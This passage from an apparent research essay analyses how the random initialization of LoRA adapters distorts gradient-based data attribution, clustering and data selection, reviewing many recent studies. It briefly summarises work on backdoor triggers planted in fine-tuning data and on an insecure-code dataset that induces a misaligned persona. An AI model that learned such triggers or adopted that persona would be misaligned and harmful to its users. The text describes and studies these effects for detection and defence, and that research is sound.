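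The difference is small, and another fine-tuned GPT-2 in the same study scored 0.169, so the result suggests only that earlier scores can be about as good as later ones. Zhang and colleagues also got similar losses from the two sets of scores when they trained on the best-scoring 60% of the data. They suggest that gradients from an untrained model still point in directions that reduce the loss. Another possible reason is that the model is less confident before fine-tuning, so its gradients have shrunk less.

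The experiment didn't use LoRA. With LoRA, scores computed before training would also depend entirely on the random matrix A. LESS did worse without warm-up, and the GPT-2 result suggests this was not only because the model hadn't yet seen the data.

### When the two kinds of training learn different things

Even a perfect attribution method for a LoRA-trained model can be wrong about a fully fine-tuned one. LoRA can make only low-rank changes to each weight matrix, so LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach different solutions from the same data.

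A layer with two inputs and one output shows how this affects attribution. Its weights start at zero, and training minimizes squared error. One example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and another has input (0, 1) and target 0. Full fine-tuning fits both exactly, with weights of (1, 0). A rank-1 adapter whose A stays fixed at (1, 1) forces the two weights to be equal, so its best fit is (0.5, 0.5). The table shows what each model predicts for the input (1, 0) after training on different data.

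| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA with fixed A |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples | 1 | 0.5 |
| First example only | 1 | 1 |
| Second example only | 0 | 0 |

Removing the second example has no effect on the fully tuned model, but it doubles the LoRA model's prediction. Each attribution is correct for the model it describes. In such a small layer, training A as well would remove the difference, but in a large layer a low-rank adapter can't represent every possible change.

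Real models can diverge too, as Steele's RoBERTa models did on contested examples, although different training settings might have made them more similar. An analyst who used one of these models to explain the other's errors could easily blame the wrong examples.

Matching the two models' outputs might not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 image classifier as a stand-in for a ResNet-9 and got an LDS of 0.099, compared with 0.324 for a stand-in with the target's design. Training the ResNet-18 to imitate the target's outputs raised its LDS only to 0.105. A classifier similar in design to the target, but with 1.5% of its parameters, reached 0.212. LoRA and full fine-tuning share an architecture and the same pretrained weights, which makes transfer between them more plausible. The LESSER experiments support transfer for large groups of examples but provide little evidence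 for individual ones.

None of the studies discussed here reports the LDS of both adapter gradients and full gradients on the same trained model. That comparison would need one set of models retrained with LoRA and another retrained in full, both on the same random subsets of the data. Researchers could then score both kinds of gradient against each set. If adapter gradients predicted the LoRA models well and the fully tuned models badly, while full gradients did the reverse, adapter gradients would be reliable for studying LoRA-trained models but not for studying full fine-tuning.

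## Do clusters of adapter gradients reflect the data or the adapter?

An analyst using attribution asks about a particular behaviour and can check the answer with planted examples. Clustering doesn't start from a question, and it puts every example in some group, so a group produced only by the adapter's random values can look as tidy as one that reflects a shared skill. The most distinct clusters in the studies below probably do reflect the data, because they match recognizable tasks and their members are too similar for chance to explain. The evidence is much weaker for loose clusters and for those that don't follow the labels people give the data.

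### From gradients to groups

A typical method computes one adapter gradient per example, scales it to length 1, and groups gradients that point in similar directions. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, starts with k centres. It assigns each gradient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

The analyst also has to choose k, the number of groups, which *GradientSpace* does automatically. After warm-up, it collects the gradients of a small validation set and uses singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that together account for 80% to 95% of their squared length. It runs k-means in the space these directions span and picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. This score compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other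 group, and equals 1 for perfectly tight, separate groups. The method then goes through the full dataset in batches, assigning each gradient to the closest centre and updating the centres from recent members, so it doesn't need to store all the gradients. Finally, it trains a separate adapter, called an expert, on each group, and a small text classifier sends each new prompt to one expert.

A good silhouette score does not show that the groups come from the data. In the earlier example with 1,000 perpendicular gradients, a rank-1 adapter turned a dataset without groups into two groups. After the gradients are scaled to length 1, all those in a group are identical, so the silhouette score would be exactly 1.

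### Merging and splitting

A low-rank adapter can put unrelated examples in the same cluster by chance. Suppose many examples have the same output derivative in some layer, perhaps because the correct answer to each is "yes". Before training, their gradients in that layer differ only in the r numbers that A computes from the input. At rank 8, two such examples with perpendicular inputs have a cosine above 0.5 about 9% of the time, so in a set of 1,000, each would appear to have roughly 85 neighbours. Averaging over many layers makes these chance matches rare, unless a few matrices dominate the gradient.

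The same uneven weighting of input directions can split a real group. Suppose each member's input consists of a shared part and an individual part of equal length, so the cosine between any two members' inputs is 0.5. If A gives the shared part a weight of 1.5, the cosine rises to 0.6, and if the weight is 0.5, it falls to 0.33. At rank 8, both weights are only one standard deviation from the average, so whether the members cluster together can depend on the draw of A.

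As B grows during training, examples with similar inputs can also have similar gradients for A, even if they push the output in different ways. This may have contributed to the high similarity between clean and contested examples in Steele's LoRA run, though differences in training could also explain it.

Rare groups may be the easiest to lose, because B may have little weight along their output directions if the warm-up sample missed them. If 20 examples share an unusual behaviour, a random 5% sample has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of missing them all.

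### Clusters that cross subjects

*GradientSpace* tested its method on 12,000 examples drawn equally from finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. It found seven clusters, some of which mixed subjects. The most distinctive words in one were "function", "return", "price" and "calculate", which suggests a mixture of code and finance. Another combined mathematics with programming. The paper plausibly interprets these clusters as skills that several subjects share, but an adapter that merged unrelated examples would also produce mixed clusters.

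The paper uses LoRA gradients because they take less compute and, in its description, compactly represent the full gradient, but it doesn't compare them with full gradients. Its "full-dimensional" gradients are the complete gradients of a rank-32 adapter, without a further random projection. Projecting them to 8,192 numbers, as in LESS, would add an error of only about 0.011. The random A in one rank-32 adapter adds an error of up to 0.18, or about 0.012 when averaged over 200 equally weighted matrices. Skipping the projection may therefore remove only about half of the random error's variance.

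A second experiment has the same ambiguity. For 500 pairs of sentences, the similarity of the adapter gradients had little relation to the similarity of the sentences' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). The paper concludes that similar texts can teach a model different things. Errors in the gradient similarities would also weaken the relation, and the errors from A are largest for short texts. Full gradients for the same 500 pairs would show how much the adapter weakened the relation.

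The clusters did help with training. For Llama-2-7B on the mixed data, experts trained on gradient clusters reached 59.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for clusters of text embeddings, 48.1% for a single adapter and 38.3% for random groups. The gradient clusters must contain some useful information, but a partly wrong grouping could also beat these alternatives.

### The same clusters from the same adapter

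Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*, also trained one expert per gradient cluster, but combined the predictions of all the experts. They first trained an adapter on the whole dataset for two epochs, then computed Adam-scaled gradients at both checkpoints, projected them to 8,192 dimensions and averaged them. They computed these gradients only from the instructions, because a new prompt has no response yet when the method matches it to the clusters. The BIRCH algorithm then grouped the gradients into eight to ten clusters.

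In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues got identical or similar clusters with different random seeds, and they describe the clustering as robust. But the seeds changed only the clustering, and the gradients came from the same adapter, so a grouping that doesn't reflect the data can also pass this test. In the rank-1 example, any reasonable clustering algorithm would find the same two meaningless groups every time.

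The main text doesn't describe clustering with a different random initialization of the adapter. Li and colleagues did train three more adapters independently for a comparison method that averages several models. Clustering the same examples with each adapter's gradients would have tested whether the groups depend on the adapter.

There is some reason to expect the adapter to affect the clusters. When Li and colleagues reduced the random projection from 8,192 numbers to 512, accuracy fell noticeably, and on one benchmark it dropped below that of the single adapter. A projection to 512 numbers adds an error of about 0.044, and rank-8 adapters on 100 equally weighted matrices would add about 0.035 at the start of training. If the projection error lowers a method's accuracy, the adapter error could too. This is only suggestive, because training and longer texts change the estimate.

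Accuracy also doesn't reliably show whether the groups are real. With rank-8 adapters on Gemma-2b, the method scored 20.41% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 18.61% for the single adapter. Random groups of the same sizes scored 20.30%, so nearly all of the gain came from combining several experts. At rank 64, the method scored 27.33%, the single adapter 26.39% and random groups 26.87%, so about half of the gain depended on the gradient clusters. Random groups did far worse in *GradientSpace*, probably because it sends each prompt to only one expert, trained on a fraction of the data.

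### Components instead of clusters

An example can involve more than one skill, such as arithmetic and writing a numbered list. Rosser (2026) allowed for this in *Gradient Atoms* by using sparse dictionary learning, which expresses each gradient as a weighted sum of a few shared components.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instruction examples, using rank-8 adapters with 2.2 million parameters on the query and value matrices in all 34 blocks. For each A and B matrix, Rosser kept the gradient's components along 50 principal curvature directions, 6,800 numbers in all, and rescaled them so that equal steps in any direction would change the loss by roughly the same amount. Dictionary learning then found 500 components. To measure a component's coherence, Rosser took the 20 examples that used it most and averaged the cosines between their original adapter gradients.

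Only five components had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. Those five corresponded to short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction (0.672), yes-or-no questions (0.647), simple arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into categories (0.614). Rosser regards most of the 457 components below 0.1 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

We can estimate how much coherence chance alone would produce. Suppose the examples are unrelated except that they have the same output derivatives, and B is still zero. Each gradient depends on eight random numbers in each of the 68 adapted matrices, or 544 numbers. Among 5,000 such gradients, the 20 closest to an arbitrary direction have an average cosine of about 0.02 with one another. If only ten matrices contributed to the gradient, the average would be 0.11. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the top five components, but it could explain some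 of those with coherence near 0.1. The coherence of randomly chosen examples would be a better baseline, but the paper doesn't report it.

The adapter may also have influenced what kind of groups appeared. Rosser found that components reflect the type of task more than its subject, so questions about science and history are grouped together if both need a one-word answer. This may well be how models learn, but the gradient for B compresses only the inputs, which would also favour grouping examples by similar answers over similar subjects. Full gradients of the same examples could distinguish between the two explanations.

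### What steering tests

To test whether the components affect the model's behaviour, Rosser then converted a component back into a change to the adapter's parameters, added or subtracted it at five strengths, and counted how often the model showed the behaviour in its answers to 100 questions. The table gives the most extreme rates across all settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
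|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that this component is related to lists, despite its low coherence. The smaller increases are less certain, because a rate near 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points with 100 questions, and picking the best of ten settings exaggerates the effect. The reductions are also hard to interpret, because a badly damaged model would produce few lists or yes-or-no answers, and the yes-or-no component did make the model incoherent at high strengths. The study doesn't test changes of the same size in random directions, which would show how much of the reduction is general damage.

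Successful steering shows that a direction in the adapter's parameters controls a behaviour in that model, but not that the examples used to find the direction form a group in the data. In the two-weight example with A = (1, 1), increasing B's single number raises the output for both examples, although their full gradients are perpendicular. A steering test would therefore support grouping them. That grouping is correct for this adapter, but with A = (1, −1) the same change to B would move the two outputs in opposite directions.

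Rosser computed the coherence score from the original gradients to make sure that a component was not an artefact of the reduction to 6,800 numbers. Those gradients come from the same adapter, so the score guards against errors in the reduction but not against errors from the adapter itself.

### Removing the shared direction

All the gradients in a dataset may share a large component, which makes every pair look similar. For example, the gradients (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) have a cosine of 0.83, but they point in opposite directions once the shared component (1, 0) is removed.

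A large shared part can also affect the choice of clusters. If every gradient has a cosine of 0.9 with the shared direction, that direction accounts for 81% of the gradients' squared length. A rule that keeps just enough directions to cover 80% would keep only the shared one and drop the differences between examples.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *G3-LoRA*, removed the shared direction before grouping data for a video generator, Wan2.1. They averaged the adapter gradients in each of 17 categories, such as camera motion and human anatomy, and compared every pair of averages. All 136 pairs had positive cosines. After they removed the part of each average that lay along the gradient of a mixed batch, 75 pairs had negative cosines. In a second video model, CogVideoX-2B, 81 to 87 pairs were negative, depending on the sample of videos.

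The count alone doesn't show that the categories conflict. If the mixed gradient is the average of the category gradients, the remainders after subtracting it must add up to zero. For 17 remainders of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/16, so about half of the pairs would have negative cosines even if the remainders were random.

The size and stability of the cosines are better evidence. Some pairs of categories had cosines far from zero, such as material and thermotics (0.841), which both concern physical changes, and clothing consistency and thermotics (−0.818). When Song and colleagues drew new samples of videos, the new cosines correlated with the original ones at 0.847. The cosines also weakly predicted how a small training step on one category would change the loss on held-out videos from another (rank correlation 0.256).

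They used the cosines to form five groups, trained an expert on each and merged the experts into one adapter. The merged adapter scored 48.18 on a video benchmark, and the original model scored 47.07. The score was 47.35 when they left the shared direction in, and 46.38 and 45.82 for two random groupings. These differences are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain over the original model runs from −0.08 to 2.26.

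Song and colleagues suggest that the shared direction could come from the video resolution, the prompts or the LoRA parameterization. One of their diagnostics suggests the adapter plays some part. The weight changes learned by the five experts had cosines of 0.73 to 0.94 with one another. If A stays near its starting values, independently drawn rank-8 A matrices in a wide layer would give cosines close to zero, because each would confine the weight changes to different input directions. The experts therefore probably started from the same A. Drawing new videos would not reveal an error from this shared starting point.

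The shared direction can also reflect the most important property of the data. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) model each example's gradient as a task part plus a part that all examples share. For the insecure-code dataset, which makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, they argue that the shared part is a malicious persona. They estimated it from the weight changes of a first LoRA run, then trained again while blocking updates in that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the misaligned answers and retained 98% of the task performance. An analyst who automatically removed the shared direction before clustering could therefore delete the evidence of what makes the dataset dangerous.

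The estimate by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues may depend on the adapter. They treat the LoRA weight change as proportional to the sum of full gradients, but early in training it is closer to that sum multiplied by AᵀA. The input directions they find are therefore limited to the row space of the adapter matrix A.

### Recovering known groups

Clustering can be tested more directly on data whose groups are already known. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on solutions written by two teacher models. Clustering the gradients from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model identified which teacher wrote each solution with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 combines the share of solutions attributed to a teacher that are actually that teacher's with the share of the teacher's solutions that are correctly identified.

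This is strong evidence for gradient clustering in general, but showing what an adapter changes would require clustering the same solutions twice, once with adapter gradients and once with full gradients. The task may also be easy, because two teachers can differ in vocabulary, layout and length, and a simple text classifier might do equally well. Wu and colleagues also used gradient clustering on a mathematics dataset without known groups, and improved results by up to 10% over standard training. Like the accuracy of the expert models, this improvement shows that the groups are useful but doesn't establish that they are the true ones.

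### Covering more gradient groups

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, tested whether gradient groups matter by changing how many training examples came from each. They trained a small language model, MPNet, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They divided the examples for each of the task's three possible answers into eight groups, using gradients of the full query matrix in one layer. They computed these gradients before LoRA training, so the adapter could not have created the groups.

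Zhang and colleagues then trained adapters on subsets of 17,526 examples, all with the same mix of answers. In the balanced subset, each group supplied an eighth of the examples for its answer. In the most uneven one, the largest group supplied 55% and the smallest 0.2%. If the groups had been arbitrary, adapters trained on these two subsets should have performed about equally well. Those trained on the balanced subset did better on the test set at all four ranks, and did better again in all 12 comparisons using subsets rebuilt with new random seeds.

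Zhang and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as the rank increases, but only some of the results show this. From rank 4 to rank 64, the advantage in validation accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.31 percentage points, while the advantage in test accuracy hardly changed, from 1.16 to 1.10. With another model, DeBERTa, the test advantage fell from 2.18 points at rank 16 to 1.62 at rank 64. On a question-answering task, it rose from 5.50 to 6.79. On that task, balanced data at rank 16 also beat the most uneven data at rank 64, with accuracies of 72.16% and 69.27%.

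These results show that the groups capture differences that matter for training, but not that the boundaries between them are natural. If the gradients varied continuously, any way of dividing them into regions could give a similar result, because the uneven version would leave some regions nearly empty. The grouping avoided the adapter's errors but may have introduced similar ones, because Zhang and colleagues randomly compressed both the layer's input and its output derivative to 16 numbers. This compression can add an error of about 0.25 for unrelated single-token examples.

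### Separating data structure from adapter structure

Known labels are most informative when simpler features can't predict them. A researcher could mix tasks with similar vocabulary and answer lengths, then compare adapter-gradient clusters with clusters based on the text alone. Adding a task too rare to appear in most warm-up samples would also show whether B's warm-up training hides small groups.

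When a cluster contains examples with different labels, the labels can't show whether it reflects the data or the adapter. Comparing it with clusters from a second random draw of A can help. To keep the model the same, the researcher can add the trained adapter's change to the frozen weights and attach a new adapter with a different random A and B = 0. Any change in the clusters then comes from A. But every gradient for A is zero when B = 0, so testing a method that relies on a trained B requires repeating the warm-up from a different draw.

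The adjusted Rand index measures how closely two groupings agree. It equals 1 if they are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. Clustering the same gradients again with different seeds gives a reference value, because clusters from two draws of A can't be expected to agree better than clusters from two runs on identical data.

The remaining comparison is with clusters of the same examples' full gradients. Taking full gradients first for only the matrices that have adapters, and then for all the matrices, would separate the effect of compression from the effect of leaving layers out. After a random projection to 8,192 numbers each, the full gradients of 5,000 examples take up only about 164 megabytes. Adapter gradients are also quick to repeat at this scale, since Rosser's whole analysis took about 25 minutes after fine-tuning and the curvature estimate.

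If clusters change when A is redrawn but stay stable with full gradients, the random compression causes the change. If several adapters produce similar clusters that differ from those in the full gradients, the cause is more likely something the adapters share, such as their placement or the warm-up data. Clusters that appear under several draws of A and in the full gradients are the most likely to reflect real structure in the data. Even these could reflect a feature such as answer length, so someone still has to read the examples.

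## How much does the random initialization draw matter?

Rankings, selected sets and clusters could all change when A starts from different random values. The size of the change is unknown, because no published study appears to redraw A alone and compare the results. Some studies changed A together with other parts of training, and others measured randomness in models without adapters. These studies and the variance formula suggest that a new draw would rarely hide a strong similarity but could replace a sizeable share of the top-ranked examples when scores are close.

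### What a random seed can change

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it can affect an attribution study in four ways. Before training, it sets the initial values of A. During training, it usually sets the order of the data and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. Both affect B, and therefore the model. After training, a seed may set the random projection that shortens the stored gradients. If the analyst checks the scores against retrained models, those models' seeds change the ground truth but not the scores.

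Repeating an analysis with a new seed shows only the randomness which that seed controls. For example, rank-8 adapters on 136 equally weighted matrices add an error of about 0.03, and projecting the gradients to 8,192 numbers adds about 0.011. An analyst who redraws only the projection will see the scores vary by 0.011, about a third of the combined error of 0.032. Similarly, Xia and colleagues changed the warm-up sample between trials but not the optimization seed, and Yu and colleagues changed the data order but kept the same A.

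A fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical runs either. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares ways of training models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. In that study, retraining a LoRA model with the same seed changed its predicted label on 132 of 1,709 test examples, while a fully fine-tuned model retrained with the same seed reproduced its original probabilities exactly. A test of A's draw therefore needs at least one rerun with the same draw, to measure how much the results vary when the draw doesn't change.

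### LESS scores over three training runs

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *f-INE*. They added instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden or abortion to an instruction dataset, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it three times with LoRA. They scored every training example with LESS and with their own method, f-INE. LESS averages gradient similarities, while f-INE collects them for random batches with and without the example and measures how easily the two sets of values can be told apart.

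For each example, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. The LESS scores therefore varied between runs. The paper doesn't specify what the three seeds changed, so we can't tell how much of that variation came from A.

The ratio is also a poor guide to rankings. It becomes very large when the mean score is close to zero, as the mean of a cosine often is. f-INE takes the most extreme value over many thresholds, which pushes its scores away from zero and lowers the ratio. Adding 1 to every LESS score would also lower the ratio without changing the ranking.

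A separate experiment by Panda and colleagues shows that data order alone can change attribution scores. They trained a small handwritten-digit classifier without LoRA and swapped the positions of two training images. One image received a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later. Data order could therefore also explain a difference between two LoRA runs with different seeds, even if A had no effect.

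### How a small error changes a selection

Two sets of scores can agree closely over a whole pool but select different examples. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared fresh LESS-style scores with scores that used training gradients from 40 steps earlier, to see whether reusing old gradients could save time. Across seven settings, the rank correlation was between 0.952 and 0.991, but the scores from old gradients missed 10 to 22% of the examples in the fresh top tenth.

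The setting with the lowest correlation, 0.952, had the highest overlap, at about 90%. A correlation over the whole pool is therefore a poor predictor of whether the selection will change. Su and colleagues compared two points in the same training run, so their figures don't include differences between draws of A.

To estimate the effect of such differences, suppose the correct scores in a pool follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each draw of A adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The scores from two draws would then have a correlation of about 0.92, but their top tenths would share only about 71% of their examples. With errors of 0.01, close to the earlier estimate for LESS's rank-128 adapters, the top tenths would share about 90%. These results depend on how widely the scores vary, so an analyst would need to use the actual pool's spread.

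Training on the selected data would be a poor way to detect these changes. When Su and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same selected examples, accuracy on school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points between runs, so a change of a point or two from redrawing A would be hard to see.

### Five adapters trained on the same examples

In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between adapters to select data. They trained five rank-8 adapters on the same frozen GPT-2 model, each with different initial values. They describe giving the adapters different seeds or data orders, but they also describe updating all five on each batch, which would make the data order the same. If so, the adapters would differ mainly because of the initial values of A and any dropout.

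Yuan and colleagues measured how far the length of each example's gradient had fallen since the end of epoch 1, relative to its length then. This gave each adapter a profile at each epoch, with one number per example. They plotted the profiles using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data into two dimensions. The adapters started in a similar region, moved apart quickly and then followed fairly stable paths. The points for later epochs lay closer together than those for earlier epochs, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as a sign that disagreement gradually fell.

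The map is weak evidence about how much the random draw of A matters. Every example's fall since epoch 1 is zero at epoch 1, so the common starting region appears to follow from how the fall is defined. t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances, so the later narrowing may not reflect the true distances between profiles. The profiles also contain only gradient lengths. Two adapters could produce gradients of the same length for every example but differ in which gradients point the same way, and direction matters more for attribution.

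To select data, Yuan and colleagues gave each example the score

(G₁ − G₂)/G₁ × 1/V₂

G₁ and G₂ are the example's average gradient lengths over the five adapters at epochs 1 and 2, and V₂ is the variance of the five lengths at epoch 2. (The actual formula also includes small constants that prevent division by zero.) An example whose average gradient length falls from 10 to 6 with a variance of 1 scores 0.4. One whose average falls from 10 to 4 with a variance of 3 scores only 0.2, because its gradient length varies more across the adapters.

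They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on the highest-scoring examples, then had other language models compare these models' answers with those of a model trained on the full dataset. The winning score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means the two models did equally well. With full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on 10% of the Alpaca instruction dataset, the method scored 1.16 and random selection scored 0.95. Removing the disagreement term lowered the method's score to 0.93, no better than random. Removing it also lowered scores in most other settings.

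Disagreement between adapters can therefore help select data, but the gain may come from something other than the disagreement itself. Gradient lengths of 1 and 3 have a variance of 1, while lengths of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same relative disagreement but a variance of 0.01. Dividing by the variance thus strongly favours examples whose gradients have become small. The random error from A is also largest for short texts, so they could score lower even if the adapters had learned the same thing from them.

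Yuan and colleagues kept all five adapters when they removed the disagreement term. Selecting data separately with each adapter would have shown how many of the chosen examples depend on the draw.

### The scale of A's initial values

Users can also change the variance of the random values in A. This changes the scale of A, whereas a redraw changes its directions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, varied it while fine-tuning BERT-large on text classification tasks with rank-8 adapters. The usual variance is 1/3 divided by the width of the layer's input. They replaced the 1/3 with values from 0.001 to 2 and repeated each training experiment with five seeds.

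Accuracy on clean data stayed stable over the whole range of initial variances. The variance also had little effect when Liang and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples. But it strongly affected backdoor attacks, in which they added a short string of characters to some training texts and gave those texts a fixed label, so that the string would later trigger that label. The trigger was less effective on models with a smaller initial variance, and those models' results varied less between runs.

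Liang and colleagues predicted an effect on backdoors from a kernel analysis that contains the same matrix AᵀA as the similarity scores. They also predicted that a smaller initialization variance would make models more vulnerable to flipped labels, but their experiments did not show this. They suggest that the second prediction failed because the analysis treats the kernel as fixed, while the adapter's weights change during training.

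Slower learning could also explain the result for backdoors. With plain gradient descent, raising the initialization variance 2,000-fold makes the first step's effect on the layer's weights 2,000 times larger on average. Adam reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. A model that learns more slowly may still have time to learn the main task from thousands of examples, but not a trigger that appears in only a few. If most models initialized with a small variance failed to learn the trigger, that would also explain why their results varied less.

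A redraw could have a similar effect on a single input direction, because it changes the weight that A gives to that direction. An adapter may therefore learn a trigger along that direction faster with some draws than with others, even if its accuracy on ordinary text is the same. Liang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the initial values from the seed's other effects, so their experiments don't test this.

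### Stable accuracy and unstable predictions

Attribution may vary across draws of A even when the resulting models are equally accurate. In seed replications, accuracy sometimes changes with the seed, and predictions can change even when accuracy does not.

*How Small Can You Go?* (2026) reports accuracy over three seeds for a 60-million-parameter model that turns questions into database queries.

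| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 0.386 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.063 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.458 | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.041 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.534 | 0.450 | 0.490 | 0.042 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.596 | 0.552 | 0.524 | 0.036 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.604 | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.013 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.712 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.008 |

Seed 42 gave the best result in every row, and also in two other LoRA configurations. If the seeds had no shared effect across these eight configurations, one seed would come first in all of them about once in 2,000 times. A is unlikely to explain this pattern, because full fine-tuning has no A and the size of A changes with the rank. Something else the seed controls, such as data order, probably does. The variation between seeds is largest at the lowest rank, as one would expect if it came from A, but the low-rank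 models were also much less accurate, which may have left more room for variation.

In a larger study, accuracy varied little between seeds, but some individual predictions changed. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained rank-8 adapters to identify which of three statements about an image was true. They used training sets of four sizes and trained on each with three new seeds, keeping the examples in each set fixed. The seed changed A's initial values, the data order and dropout. Average error was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size, and its standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.38 percentage points. Two runs that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 test items.

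This is possible because errors can move from one item to another without changing their total. On average, about 60% of the items that either of two runs on the same data got wrong were wrong in both. If each run made 40 errors, they would share about 30, and each would have about 10 of its own. An analyst trying to explain one of those 10 errors would find a mistake in one model and a correct answer in the other.

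In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found much less stable accuracy. They trained a language model to reason in Greek three times with rank-32 adapters, changing only the seed, which set A's initial values and the data order. Average scores on a set of reasoning tests were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The share of true statements that the model recognized as true was 84.7% with one seed and 17.3% with another. But all three models consistently reasoned in Greek. Stability across runs therefore depends on the behaviour, and overall accuracy may not be a good guide to whether a particular behaviour is stable enough to explain.

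Even identical predictions would not guarantee stable attribution. In the two-weight example, suppose a positive output is correct for the input (1, 0). With s = 1 and b = 1, adapters with A = (1, 1) and A = (1, −1) both output 1 and classify the input correctly. Suppose we then score a training example with input (0, 1) against this query, using an output derivative of 1 for both examples. The dot product of the two examples' adapter gradients is 1 under the first adapter and −1 under the second, so the same training example helps the query in one model and harms it in the other.

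### The scored model and the ground truth

In *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) separated two sources of randomness that most studies combine. To test the effect of randomness in the attributed model, they trained five models with different seeds and compared each model's scores with the same retraining results. To test the effect of randomness in the ground truth, they fixed the model's training seed and compared its scores with retraining results for five collections of random data subsets.

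The two tests used a digit classifier with about 110,000 parameters and an image classifier with 4.83 million. In both, each method's LDS was fairly stable, except for methods with scores close to zero. The error bars show the standard error of the mean over five repetitions, so the standard deviation across repetitions was about 2.2 times as large.

These are small models without LoRA. A stable LDS also doesn't mean the individual scores are stable. Two sets of scores can each correlate at 0.3 with the retraining results for a query, but if they have nothing else in common, their predictions correlate with each other at only about 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Deng and colleagues don't report how closely the scores from the five models agree with one another, which is the comparison an analyst would need.

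For LoRA, the ground truth also depends on how researchers choose the initial A when they retrain. If every retrained model starts with the same A, the experiment tests attribution for that draw. Redrawing A for each model tests attribution for LoRA training in general, but adds noise that an attribution method can't predict from the data. Retraining several times on each subset and averaging the outputs reduces this noise.

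### Averaging scores over several draws

TRAK (Park et al.) is the main precedent for reducing random error by averaging. It trains several models independently on the same data. For each model, it computes the gradient similarity between a training example and the query, corrected for curvature. It also computes 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training example's correct label. TRAK averages each quantity over the models, then multiplies the two averages.

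Deng and colleagues tested TRAK using 1, 10 and 50 models. For a simple linear classifier, TRAK did worse than standard influence functions when it used one model, but about as well when it used ten or more. For an image classifier, a music generator and a small text generator, TRAK was the only method in the library with an LDS clearly above zero, and it needed averaging over models to get there.

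This averaging covers several sources of randomness at once, because independently trained models can differ in both initial values and data order. Zhang and colleagues, who compared attribution scores for GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, also ran an experiment that better isolates the initial values. They computed TRAK scores from small, untrained image models with random weights. The scores still predicted retraining results better than chance, and averaging over more models improved them. Data order and dropout can't explain this improvement, though new random projections might have contributed.

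When an adapter is untrained (B = 0), averaging the dot products from K random draws of A at rank r gives, up to a constant factor, exactly the dot product from a single adapter of rank Kr whose A stacks the K matrices. Eight draws at rank 8 are therefore equivalent to one draw at rank 64. By the variance formula, using eight draws instead of one at rank 8 reduces the largest error for two unrelated single-token examples in one layer from 0.35 to 0.125. Each halving of the error takes four times as many draws.

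Separate draws let an analyst estimate the size of the error from how much their scores differ. Stacking the matrices into one higher-rank adapter gives an equally accurate score but doesn't allow this estimate.

The analyst should average the dot products and squared lengths across draws before computing a cosine, because averaging the cosines would keep their low-rank bias regardless of the number of draws. Averaging curvature-corrected scores can also leave a bias, because they depend on the inverse of a matrix that changes with A.

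The compute needed for several draws depends on whether the adapters need training. At B = 0, several adapters can share one backward pass because none of them changes the model's output. The main extra work is storing and comparing more gradients. With trained adapters, each draw needs its own warm-up and its own gradients. Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on one A100 GPU to compute the gradients for LESS, so five draws would take 240 hours, plus five warm-up runs. TRAK's running time also grows almost in proportion to the number of models. For the image classifier in *dattri*, TRAK took 37 seconds with one model, 316 with ten and 1,549 with fifty.

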